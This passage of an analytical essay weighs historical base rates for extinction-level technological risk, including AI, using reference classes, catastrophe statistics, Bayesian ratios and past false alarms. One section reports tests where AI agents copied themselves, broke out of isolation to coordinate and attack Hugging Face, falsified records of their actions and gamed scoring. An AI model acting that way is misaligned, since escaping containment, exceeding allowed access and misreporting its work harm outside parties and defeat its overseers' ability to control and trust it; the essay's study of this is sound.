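The historical record doesn't show that humanity has been lucky, because an urn with few or no black balls would have produced the same history. Showing luck requires evidence that humanity came close to disaster, and people disagree about that even for nuclear weapons. Bostrom cites one estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war, but he also notes that prominent scholars of international security think the danger was always very low.

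The urn picture also assumes that later draws are like earlier ones. People may have found the easiest inventions first, and those may have been the least powerful. Whether a ball is black also depends on the state of the world when it is drawn. A technology that lets any individual destroy a city is ruinous if some people want to destroy cities and the police cannot stop them, but much less so if nobody wants to or the police can stop those who do. Bostrom includes this in his definition by asking what happens if states stay as weak at policing and cooperating as they are now. A single rate at which inventions cause catastrophe averages over all of these differences.

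### Why a clean record may be worth less than it seems

People who study human extinction face an *observer selection effect*, a bias that arises because someone has to exist to collect the evidence. Nobody would survive an extinction to record it. Similarly, a researcher who studied the danger of Russian roulette by interviewing only living players would find that none of them had ever lost, even if nine out of ten players had died.

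How much this survivorship effect weakens the record is disputed. Imagine a thousand planets with civilisations, where technology is either harmless or destroys nine civilisations in ten. Every surviving historian looks back on a clean record under either theory, but a thousand planets would still have historians under the first and only a hundred under the second. A historian who thinks she might easily never have existed can therefore count her existence as evidence for the first theory, at odds of ten to one, which is the same weight the beta calculation gives to a clean record, while one who takes her existence for granted gets no evidence from it.

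Someone unsure which historian is reasoning correctly should give the record some weight, but less than it has in the calculation. Freitas-Groff notes that people could only have evolved on a planet that had been safe for a very long time, and that this effect might make natural dangers look smaller than recent man-made ones. He thinks it causes much less distortion for dangers as recent as nuclear war and engineered pathogens.

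Survivorship bias matters much less for smaller catastrophes. If an event kills a tenth of humanity, nine-tenths survive to record it, so a history without such events is nearly as informative as it seems. Smaller catastrophes are also easier to learn from because some have happened, which let Steinhardt calculate historical rates for them.

The number of past catastrophes depends on the threshold used to define them. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that one definition of a global catastrophe requires ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, while another requires the death of 10% of the world's population. Both world wars and the 1918 influenza meet the first threshold. Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's population is more than twice the share that those three events killed together, so a count that uses it may again be zero. The record is worse for individual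 societies. Bostrom writes that European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, although those peoples had not invented them.

Estimating the chance of extinction from the frequency of smaller catastrophes requires an assumption about how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger. This works well for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, physics connects an asteroid's size to the energy it releases, and the same relationship holds for impacts that nobody has seen. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote AI as Normal Technology, are generally sceptical of such estimates but accept asteroids as an exception.

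Extrapolating from past accidents works badly for AI. Freitas-Groff fitted several curves to the number of people harmed in a database of accidents involving AI systems. With a normal distribution, which makes extreme events vanishingly rare, the chance of AI killing eight billion people in a given year came out as zero. With a Pareto distribution, which makes huge events rare but much more likely than a normal distribution does, it was as high as 1 in 10,000. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit. At most a few dozen of the incidents involved deaths, and he warns readers not to trust any of these results much.

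### The dispute over which class AI belongs to

Someone relaxed about AI can put the rate of catastrophe close to zero, because people have made a great many inventions, including dozens that looked threatening, and none of them killed everyone. An opponent can put it close to 100% by arguing that AI would be less like an invention than like a more intelligent successor, and that earlier kinds of human repeatedly disappeared as more intelligent ones took their place. Each can reject the other's comparison and offer a new one, which people who follow these debates call *reference class tennis*.

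The successor comparison is weaker than a rate near 100% suggests. Some early human species evolved into later ones, which is not extinction in the relevant sense. Neanderthals are a better example. Bostrom thinks our ancestors' superior technology probably helped drive them extinct, but the two groups also interbred, and many people alive today carry some Neanderthal genes. Greater intelligence also does not always bring dominance. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

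The comparison with inventions has an equally serious weakness. Almost all past inventions did nothing until a person used them, whereas the main worry about superhuman AI is that it might pursue goals of its own. If that worry is justified, past inventions are little guide to the risk from AI, but if AI remains a tool, the fate of the Neanderthals is irrelevant. AI also gives less cause for worry than a new species in one respect, because people design AI systems and can test them first, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans would be like. The disagreement over which class AI belongs to is therefore mostly about whether AI will act on its own and whether its designers can control its goals, and counting past cases cannot settle either question.

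Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no reference class fits extinction through AI. They concede that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has one correct reference class. They argue that a base rate is only as good as the resemblance between the process that produced the past cases and the one that will produce the new case. That resemblance is nearly perfect for coin tosses but, in their view, too poor to use for extinction through AI. They consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and say that none of these bears on the two most important questions, whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They accept that history can offer qualitative lessons, but they don't think it can provide numbers that a government could use to justify restrictions.

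Some critics object that debates over base rates become "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class that supports its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, so a set of them can show what range of starting points is reasonable even if no single one is right. The set also shows what a person has to believe to reach a given number. In his collection, only the large animals killed off by humans give a probability of extinction well above one half, so someone who starts from 70% is in effect relying on that case. He adds that good forecasters usually begin with a base rate and then adjust it, and that a reference class should start a discussion rather than settle it.

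This reply works against people who treat their own number as the only one history supports. Someone who says that the record of technology proves the danger is negligible, or that the record of species proves doom, has chosen one reference class and ignored the rest. The reply also means that people who think no reference class fits can't take comfort from the good record of past inventions, because that record is a reference class too.

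A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is a very loose limit on priors, though. The expected loss at the top is more than 1,600 times that at the bottom, and a government could reasonably respond to the two very differently. The ends are also uncertain, because they depend on which classes Freitas-Groff thought of and how he weighted them. If AI is unlike all of those classes, the true risk could lie outside the range. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such numbers cannot justify a policy by themselves.

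The range is more useful for assigning the burden of proof. Anyone whose starting estimate is below 1 in 10,000 or above 1 in 6 needs a reason specific to AI, such as evidence that its designers can or cannot correct it. So does anyone who moves from one part of the range to another, and most disagreement about AI is within the range.

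## Which features make a technology more dangerous than average

To rate a technology as more dangerous than the average past invention, we need to know which of its features make it more dangerous. Past inventions are little help here, because none has wiped out humanity or, by Steinhardt's count, even killed 1% of it. He therefore studied the events that have killed large parts of humanity and asked which technologies resemble their causes.

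### The deadliest events on record

For *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He left out technological disasters because they had killed far fewer people, and genocides because the figures for wars already include many of them. He divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He then listed the events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity and, separately, those that killed at least 1% in less than a decade.

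| Kind of event | Killed at least 0.1% | Killed at least 1% within a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Wars | 33 | 5 |
| Famines | 28 | 8 |
| Epidemics | 15 | 4 |
| Forced labour | 6 | 0 |
| Natural disasters | 3 | 0 |
| All | 85 | 17 |
| Since 1500 | 51 | 11 |

Eleven events since 1500 meet the strict definition, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year. In the data, the frequency of events that kill a share *r* of humanity is roughly proportional to 1/*r*, and Steinhardt used this pattern to estimate the rate of bigger disasters. An event that kills 10% should be a tenth as frequent as one that kills 1%, which gives 0.2% a year, or about 5% over the next 25 years. The yearly rate equals one event in five centuries, so the estimate depends more on the fitted curve than on a count of past events.

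The curve also fits smaller disasters poorly. It predicts that disasters killing 0.1% of humanity occur at a rate of 20% a year, but the listed disasters give a rate of only 8%. Steinhardt suggests that historians may have missed many of the smaller ones, or that the true distribution is log-normal, in which case the largest disasters would be rarer than 1/*r* implies.

Steinhardt acknowledges another reporting bias. The number of recorded events jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Starting the count in 1500 reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, so the true rate in earlier centuries may have been higher than 2%. The rate today may be lower, since the wider list has nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century and one of each in the second. He thinks better food supplies may have made famines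 permanently rarer, but he credits the decline in wars to American dominance, which may not last.

### What drives other species extinct

No human extinction appears in these lists, so Steinhardt also looked at other species. Judging from fossils, a typical species has about a one in a million chance of dying out in a given year. At that rate, about 4% of mammal species would have disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, but about 34% did. Steinhardt follows a 2006 review by Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky, who concluded that human hunting and disruption of habitats were the main cause in many regions, and that a changing climate worsened the losses.

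Most predators never drive their prey to extinction. The prey evolve defences, and if they become scarce, the predators starve, which lets the prey recover. Neither check worked well against humans. They hunted in coordinated groups with tools, often killing animals that had no experience of them, and they ate so many kinds of food that their numbers held up when one kind of prey ran out. Pathogens usually face a similar limit, because a germ that kills nearly all its hosts runs out of new ones to infect, unless it can survive for a long time outside a host or live in another species.

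The ability to multiply is dangerous mainly when the victims have no adapted defences and whatever is multiplying does not depend on them for its own survival. The second condition matters for AI because a system that relied on people to run its power stations would endanger itself by wiping them out, as would a predator with only one kind of prey.

Humanity's long survival limits how worried people should be about extinction from natural events such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. Using only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, Snyder-Beattie (2019) estimates that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, and probably below 1 in 87,000 (about 0.1% a century). Our survival record sets no such limit for dangers that our ancestors never faced. A new technology therefore lacks this source of reassurance,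 though novelty doesn't itself make it dangerous.

### From resemblance to probability

Steinhardt sorts most causes of past catastrophes into three groups: natural events on a regional or global scale, newly arrived organisms that multiply and adapt, and coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power. All three either start out large or can become large through copying or coordination. He argues that being a technology does little to raise the risk, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition. Sharing properties with the things that did cause catastrophes raises the risk more.

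The first half of this inference depends on classifying events by their immediate cause. Aircraft and artillery did much of the killing in the world wars, and ships carried the diseases that caused most of the deaths in the European colonisation of the Americas. Steinhardt counts these events as wars and epidemics, although he stresses that most catastrophes had several causes. A safer version of his claim is that no technology has killed 1% of humanity by accident, or without war or disease.

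Steinhardt goes from resemblance to a number by judgment. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance that some catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years, and leaves the justification to another essay. Bayes' rule makes this kind of step easier to inspect:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. Here the evidence is that a technology has some feature, such as the ability to copy itself. If 80% of the inventions that would cause extinction have this feature and 8% of the harmless ones do, the ratio is 80/8, or 10.

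Freitas-Groff's one-by-one count of threatening inventions gives a prior of 0.61%, or odds of 1 to 163. Multiplying the odds by 10 gives 10 to 163, a probability of 10/173, or about 5.8%. In terms of cases, out of 16,400 inventions, 100 would cause extinction and 16,300 would not. Self-copying inventions would make up 80 of the 100 and 1,304 of the 16,300, so 80 of every 1,384 self-copying inventions, again about 5.8%, would cause extinction.

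A ratio of 10 makes a large difference, but the answer still depends heavily on the prior. These are the results for three of the priors that came out of counting past inventions:

| Prior | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.61% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 15.5% |
| 6.33% | 16.9% | 40.3% | 67.0% |

A feature can also lower the estimate if it is more common among harmless inventions than among deadly ones. Steinhardt mentions that AI might help with famines and climate change, and calm politics by making people richer. He gives these benefits limited weight because many technologies have them, whereas hardly any can multiply, adapt and coordinate. In Bayesian terms, a feature that most inventions share has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it barely changes the estimate.

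### Why nobody knows the ratio

The 80% and 8% in the example are invented. Measuring the 80% would require a collection of technologies that had caused extinction, and there are none.

Steinhardt's events are the nearest substitute, and they support a high ratio for self-replication less clearly than one might expect. Only four of the seventeen worst were epidemics, although disease also caused many of the deaths in some of the wars and famines. Nearly every organism copies itself, and very few have caused a catastrophe. People have bred wheat and brewer's yeast for thousands of years without either spreading out of control. Looking only at plagues and invasive species leaves out these harmless cases, which makes self-replication seem a stronger sign of danger than it is.

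Steinhardt also chose the features after he had seen the events. Someone else could look at the same seventeen events, notice that famines are the largest group, and conclude that catastrophes come from scarcity. By that standard, AI might make the world safer. Steinhardt found similar features in two separate records, of human disasters and of animal extinctions, which partly answers this objection. But he picked out the themes in both, and he already knew which technologies people were worried about. A stronger test would be to fix the list of features first, then check whether they predict which technologies have done the most harm on a smaller scale.

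The prior may also already include the feature. Freitas-Groff's 0.61% is the rate for inventions that seemed threatening, and the ability to spread is one thing that makes an invention seem threatening. The ratio should therefore compare how common that ability is among deadly and harmless *threatening* inventions. If half of the harmless ones on his list could spread by themselves, the ratio could not exceed 2, even if every deadly one could spread too, and the estimate would rise only to 1.2%. Alternatively, one can start from inventions in general. A thousand harmless inventions give a prior of about 0.05% by Freitas-Groff's formula, and a ratio of 10 raises this to about 0.5%, close to the 0.61% rate for threatening inventions.

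Multiplying the ratios of several features can also count the same evidence twice. Three independent features with a ratio of 10 each would raise a probability of 0.61% to 86%. But Steinhardt's features are not independent, because copying and coordination are how something small reaches a global scale. Once we know that a virus can copy itself, its ability to reach every continent adds little evidence of danger.

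Finally, the prior is a probability of extinction, while most of the evidence about features comes from events that killed a few percent of humanity. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a cause of extinction would have to reach practically everyone, in every environment where people live, without people learning about the threat and responding in time. A feature could make a disaster that kills 1% of people ten times more probable and hardly change the chance that everyone dies. Wars are an example, since the people who start them usually want their own side to survive.

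The ratio of 10 is therefore only an illustration. The method is still useful, because anyone who says that AI is "like a virus" has to state how much that resemblance should change the estimate and how many harmless things also resemble a virus.

### Five technologies compared

Steinhardt applies his list to nanotechnology, engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and AI. The table below also includes vaccination, which he does not discuss. Some of the table's columns overlap with Hansson's marks of seriousness, particularly novelty and the absence of limits in space.

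| Technology | Copies itself | Meets no adapted defences | Seeks power in coordinated groups | Can reach a global scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Mostly no: some vaccines contain live germs, but in weakened form | No: it gives people defences | No: a vaccine has no goals | Yes, but health services can stop giving it |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology | Yes by definition, if anyone can build it | Probably: no living thing has encountered it | No: the grey goo story involves no plan | Unknown: it depends on what the machines could feed on |
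| Engineered pathogens | Yes: they multiply in their hosts | Partly: designers could get round existing immunity, but vaccines and quarantine may help | Only through people who use them as weapons | Yes: the influenza of 1977 spread worldwide |
| Nuclear weapons | No: a factory has to make each one | Yes: bodies cannot adapt to blast, and shelters protect few people | Only through the rival states that own them | Yes: a large war could have effects like those of a natural disaster |
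| Advanced AI | Partly: models can do it in simplified tests | Partly: such systems are new to people, who can however test and redesign them | Partly: agents have coordinated without permission, though to pass a test | Probably: networks and suitable computers exist worldwide |

Vaccination ranks lowest, as it should, although it ranked first on experimental support for the story. Counting "yes" entries is a poor way to rank the others, however. Nuclear weapons are dangerous even though they cannot copy themselves, because states have already built thousands of them. Self-replicating nanotechnology looks about as dangerous as engineered pathogens on most of the features, but those features matter only if someone can build it, so any estimate of its danger has to include the chance that nobody can.

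The entries for AI are the least settled. They depend partly on how systems behave in tests, and much of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

### Whether AI systems have these features

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power, than at getting copies onto other computers and keeping them running. The tasks are simplified, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

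Scores rose again in 2026. In May, Palisade Research announced results from a laboratory test in which models tried to make working copies of themselves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts, and the later Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, according to *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an article on the Albanian news site Albeu. The article adds that lasting access to servers remains an obstacle outside the laboratory, since renting them usually requires a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity.

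Anthropic's researchers found that fairly small models could carry out many of the steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Stronger models completed it when the researchers removed some of the security barriers. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*, the company believes that no fully autonomous replicator exists today, but that small models could become capable of this by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

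Steinhardt had argued that people evolved to cooperate in groups of about 150, while developers could train AI systems to cooperate in much larger ones. An accident in July 2026 provided evidence about such coordination. The AI company OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had made contact anyway and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

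The agents divided up the work. One of them sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

They were looking for a way to get a passing score, which is a narrower aim than gaining power. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scoring worked. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, were missing data on some of the activity, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, so the general picture is probably more trustworthy than the exact proportions.

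Coordinated groups of people have often caused catastrophes while pursuing ordinary goals, such as land or food, so a modest goal is only somewhat reassuring. The incident is evidence that AI agents can organise themselves at scale and attack outsiders as a means to an end, but much weaker evidence that they would seek lasting control over anything.

### The deflationary reading

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures the real issues. There is a good case for this view. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a hacking test, and some of them had no honest way to do so. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during another hacking test that July. The testers had deliberately provided access to the open internet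 and switched off some safety filters. If engineers build a system to break into computers and then fail to contain it, the obvious remedy is better containment.

The known incidents also come from very large numbers of runs. Anthropic first found three incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its models might have reached the internet. The scan missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident later turned up among them, so such events may be less rare than the first count implied.

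The damage so far has been limited. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the July Hugging Face attack exposed some private data and credentials but, according to OpenAI, did not affect customer data or services. The article also cites a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His forecast is about future systems, so the July attack cannot confirm it.

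The objection to the word "rogue" is sound, but something can have these dangerous features without having intentions, as the smallpox virus did. The comparison with past catastrophes depends on whether a system can spread, get past the defences it meets and carry on when people want it to stop. The July agents got past several barriers, and OpenAI noticed the unusual activity only about a week after the attack had wound down. But the activity dwindled once many of the runs had ended, which would not have happened if the agents had been able to keep themselves going elsewhere. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) similarly distinguishes AI systems breaking out of their test environments and into other people's computers, which has already happened, from a full escape, which remains hypothetical.

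The same caution applies to the replication scores. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in the real world or would try to.

Someone unsure whether AI has a feature can average the probabilities with and without it, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. In the earlier example, 20% of the deadly inventions and 92% of the harmless ones could not copy themselves, so lacking the feature has a ratio of about 0.22 and lowers the 0.61% prior to about 0.13%. If she thinks AI is equally likely to have or lack this feature, in the sense that matters, her estimate should be the average of 0.13% and 5.8%, which is about 3%. If a system kept copies of itself running on the open internet against its operators' wishes, she should move most of the way to 5.8%, although she still would not know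 whether the ratio of 10 used to calculate that figure was right.

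## What past false alarms and ignored warnings show

People have warned about new technologies for centuries, and many of the warnings were *false alarms*, meaning that the harm was not real. A list of false alarms is not enough to support the conclusion, drawn by some prominent sceptics, that warnings about AI are probably false too. To check that conclusion, we would also need to know how many past warnings were right and how often harm came without a warning.

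### The argument from earlier panics

In a Toronto debate in June 2023, Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, argued against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. He recalled that Socrates opposed writing because it would weaken memory, that the Catholic Church feared losing control of doctrine because of the printing press, and that the Ottoman Empire banned the press, which some historians think hastened the empire's decline. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher arguing for the motion, said that AI was unprecedented because it could design and produce improved copies of itself. LeCun answered that people had said the same of computers fifty years earlier, and had once thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour.

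The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar case two weeks earlier in an essay for his venture capital firm, a16z. He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to cars, radio and the internet, has set off a "moral panic", in which people convince one another that it will destroy the world or society. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted people to stop "freaking out" about AI. He conceded that many new technologies have had bad results, that these were often the same technologies that did enormous good, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about.

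False alarms about trains don't prove that warnings about AI are wrong, so the argument from past false alarms can only be about probability. Its best version uses the likelihood ratio, which is how often people warn about dangerous technologies divided by how often they warn about harmless ones. A warning is evidence of danger only if this ratio is above 1. If every technology that matters causes a panic, as Andreessen claims, then the harmless ones do too, so the ratio cannot be above 1 and a panic is not evidence of danger.

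This version is sound if Andreessen's claim is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than sceptics usually draw. An uninformative warning gives no reason to raise or lower the probability of catastrophe estimated from base rates and the technology's features.

LeCun's second reason for calm is that, in his view, nobody has yet invented the architecture for human-level AI. Asking how to make it safe, he told The Hub, a Canadian news site, is like asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930. In February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), he described current language models as an evolution of the printing press and still thought that minds surpassing ours would probably arrive gradually, over decades.

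The turbojet comparison is more useful than the list of panics because it suggests why so many fears came to nothing. Many familiar technologies were dangerous at first. Engines caught fire until engineers learned from the burned ones where to put firewalls and extinguishers. AI could become safe in the same way if its early failures are visible and small enough to recover from. People who want priority caution for AI doubt that they will be, because a system that hid its faults, or that nobody could switch off, might leave no chance for a second attempt.

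### What one false alarm can prove

Kings once feared coffee, and almost everyone now thinks it harmless. It doesn't follow that AI will be harmless too, but people who make this popular argument may mean something more reasonable.

People who cite past false alarms in response to warnings about AI may mean one of three things. The first is that most technologies turn out well, but many of these people also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. The second is that predictions of doom always fail. But the warnings about overpopulation and cooling predicted many deaths, not the death of everyone, and events such as the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS did kill many millions. The third is only that confident people can be wrong, which is true but refutes only someone who is certain that AI will be disastrous.

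A more promising argument about AI treats coffee as one of many panics that came to nothing, but it would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers. Examples of both are easy to find. The panic over violent video games came to nothing, but people worried too little about tobacco, which killed millions, and about lead in petrol, which poisoned children.

An example also counts for little if the speaker went looking for it. A fairly chosen warning that proved false would be slight evidence that warnings tend to be false. But anyone who searches several centuries for false alarms is bound to find some, however rare they are.

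People who worry about AI sometimes make the same mistake when they point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful energy from atoms less than a day before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's error shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is hardly evidence that superhuman AI is possible. Even the alarm over coffee was not clearly false. Kings feared that people would plot revolutions in coffee houses, and some of the people behind the French Revolution did meet there.

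The lists also have survivorship bias, because a technology is listed as a false alarm only after it has turned out to be safe. Anyone who warned that airships were too dangerous for mass transport was right, so airships never appear on such a list. Comparing AI with the technologies on the list therefore assumes that AI is safe, which is what the comparison was meant to prove. A list of airships, leaded petrol and harmful pesticides would be equally poor proof that AI is dangerous.

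### The numbers a list leaves out

Learning from past warnings requires four numbers: how many technologies did serious harm and how many did not, both among those people warned about and among those they didn't. The table shows two invented worlds, each with 1,000 past technologies, 40 of which did serious harm.

| Invented numbers | World A: harmful | World A: harmless | World B: harmful | World B: harmless |
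|---|---|---|---|---|
| People warned | 30 | 60 | 2 | 60 |
| Nobody warned | 10 | 900 | 38 | 900 |

A historian could publish the same list of 60 false alarms in World A or World B. In World A, a third of the technologies that people warned about were harmful (30 of 90), compared with about 1% of the others (10 of 910). In World B, 3% of the technologies that people warned about were harmful (2 of 62), compared with 4% of the others (38 of 938), so a warning there would be very slightly reassuring. The list can't distinguish the two worlds because it omits the warnings that proved correct and all the technologies that people didn't warn about.

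In World A, two out of three warnings were false, but a technology that people had warned about was still thirty times as likely to be harmful as one that nobody had warned about. Even if LeCun and Andreessen are right that most warnings are false, a warning can be a good reason to investigate.

Real cases seldom fit the table's categories neatly, a point the US National Academies make about a similar scheme for substances that may cause cancer. A substance may slightly raise cancer risk at high doses, and whether a warning about it was "false" then depends on the specific claim in the warning.

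### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle often say that it leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. To test this, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 alleged false alarms of this kind and accepted only four as real false alarms.

Their definition has two conditions. Regulators must have suspected that an activity posed a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence must give at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They took this term from a scale used in climate science, on which it means a confidence of at least 67%. A decision to study the risk further did not count as a measure. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list how they classed every case:

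| Class | Cases | Reason for the class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain, which harmed mountain forests of spruce and fir |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The hazard or the exposure was uncertain, or scientists disputed the evidence | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Somebody raised an alarm, but regulators did not act | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
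| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics had looked at one danger and overlooked others | Nuclear power, where critics ignored radioactive waste |
| Risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk would have increased another | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False alarm | 4 | The case met both conditions | Saccharin |

Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American law required a warning label. Scientists later found that the mechanism doesn't seem to operate in humans. American regulators also held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Later reviews found the food safe to eat. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungal disease to ruin much of the crop for a second year. The disease returned but did far less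 damage, probably because of the weather.

The fourth case, swine flu, comes closest to a warning of global catastrophe. In January 1976 a new influenza strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed 40 to 50 million people, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. One member of an advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the disease spread, but the committee never properly discussed his idea. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after about 40 million Americans had been vaccinated, because the vaccine seemed to raise the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December the authorities knew of 107 cases, six of them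 fatal.

A warning can be reasonable and still turn out false. Hansen and Tickner think it is not obvious, even in hindsight, that vaccinating everyone was the wrong decision. But storing the vaccine looks better, particularly because when British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, only four had symptoms, all minor.

### How far to trust the count

Critics supplied the 88 cases as examples of needless precaution, so the sample leaves out regulations that nobody complained about. Four out of 88 is therefore not the share of all precautions that turn out to be needless. The share also depends heavily on the undecided cases. Of the 32 cases that the researchers classed as either real risks or false alarms, four, or one in eight, were false alarms. If the 32 undecided cases all proved harmless, and regulators had acted in each, 36 out of 64 would be false alarms, which is more than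 half.

The definition also suits a debate about regulation better than one about fear. The claim that the vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense and led parents to refuse it, but the claim is not among the four false alarms because no government acted on it. LeCun and Andreessen are talking about fears, so it should count for their purposes.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised a more serious objection in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He called the attempt to count false alarms an excellent idea but argued that its criteria classed uncertain risks as real. He said the researchers took regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions, set at the upper end of what was plausible, as true values. In his account, they treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin's feared risks were real, and they took ambiguous statistical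 associations for proven causes. Under such criteria, even a non-existent risk could be classed as real, which would explain why so few false alarms turned up.

Hansen and his co-authors published a response in the same journal that year. In a later account, Hansen and Tickner concede that classifying the cases is partly subjective and that other researchers might get a different number. They say they explained their reasoning openly enough for others to repeat the exercise, and they remain confident that genuine false alarms are few. They also think some companies deliberately call warnings exaggerated to avoid regulation, which would put many real risks on the critics' lists.

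Cox's objection has merit. The 28 "real risks" include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American food regulators consider generally safe. But they also include second-hand smoke, polychlorinated biphenyls and damage to the ozone layer, which would not be false alarms under any stricter standard. Accepting his objection would mostly move cases from "real" to "undecided". The study is therefore good evidence that critics have called many warnings false without showing that they were, but weaker evidence that false alarms are rare.

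A count that starts from warnings avoids part of this problem. The sociologist Allan Mazur reviewed 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, which an earlier researcher had collected for a different purpose. With decades of hindsight, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book. His count fills both cells in the top row of the table, but only for warnings that became controversies, and it leaves out harms that nobody foresaw.

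Mazur also found that valid warnings usually differed from false alarms from the start. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they did not appear amid a wave of other health scares. How much journalists hyped a warning was unrelated to whether it was true. These are only tendencies, and Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* was an exception. She wrote as a journalist and citizen, soon after other food and drug scares.

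By these standards, the warnings about AI are mixed. Some come from leading researchers such as Bengio, but often through public debates and open letters at a time when the news is full of alarm about AI. The tests of self-copying and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack are closer to the ordinary research that Mazur found reliable, but they support narrower claims than the warning that AI will kill everyone.

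### Steel's argument from history

In a book reviewed by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Daniel Steel argues for precaution on the grounds that too little of it has led to severe harm in many cases, while too much has blocked or delayed a useful technology in relatively few. He concludes that governments should avoid any decision rule that lets scientific uncertainty paralyse them. He thinks relying only on cost-benefit analysis fails this requirement, because it allows a precaution only once someone has shown that the expected benefits exceed the expected costs.

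The comparison has its own selection problem, because the harm a technology causes is easier to count than the harm of going without one. Doctors could count asbestos patients. One American estimate put the savings from irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry at up to $50 million a year, but nobody can identify the people who would have avoided food poisoning. When the European Environment Agency was preparing a collection of ignored warnings, published in 2001, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. Companies have a strong incentive to remember such cases, so this is some evidence that they are rare, though it depends on the editors' judgment of what was suitable.

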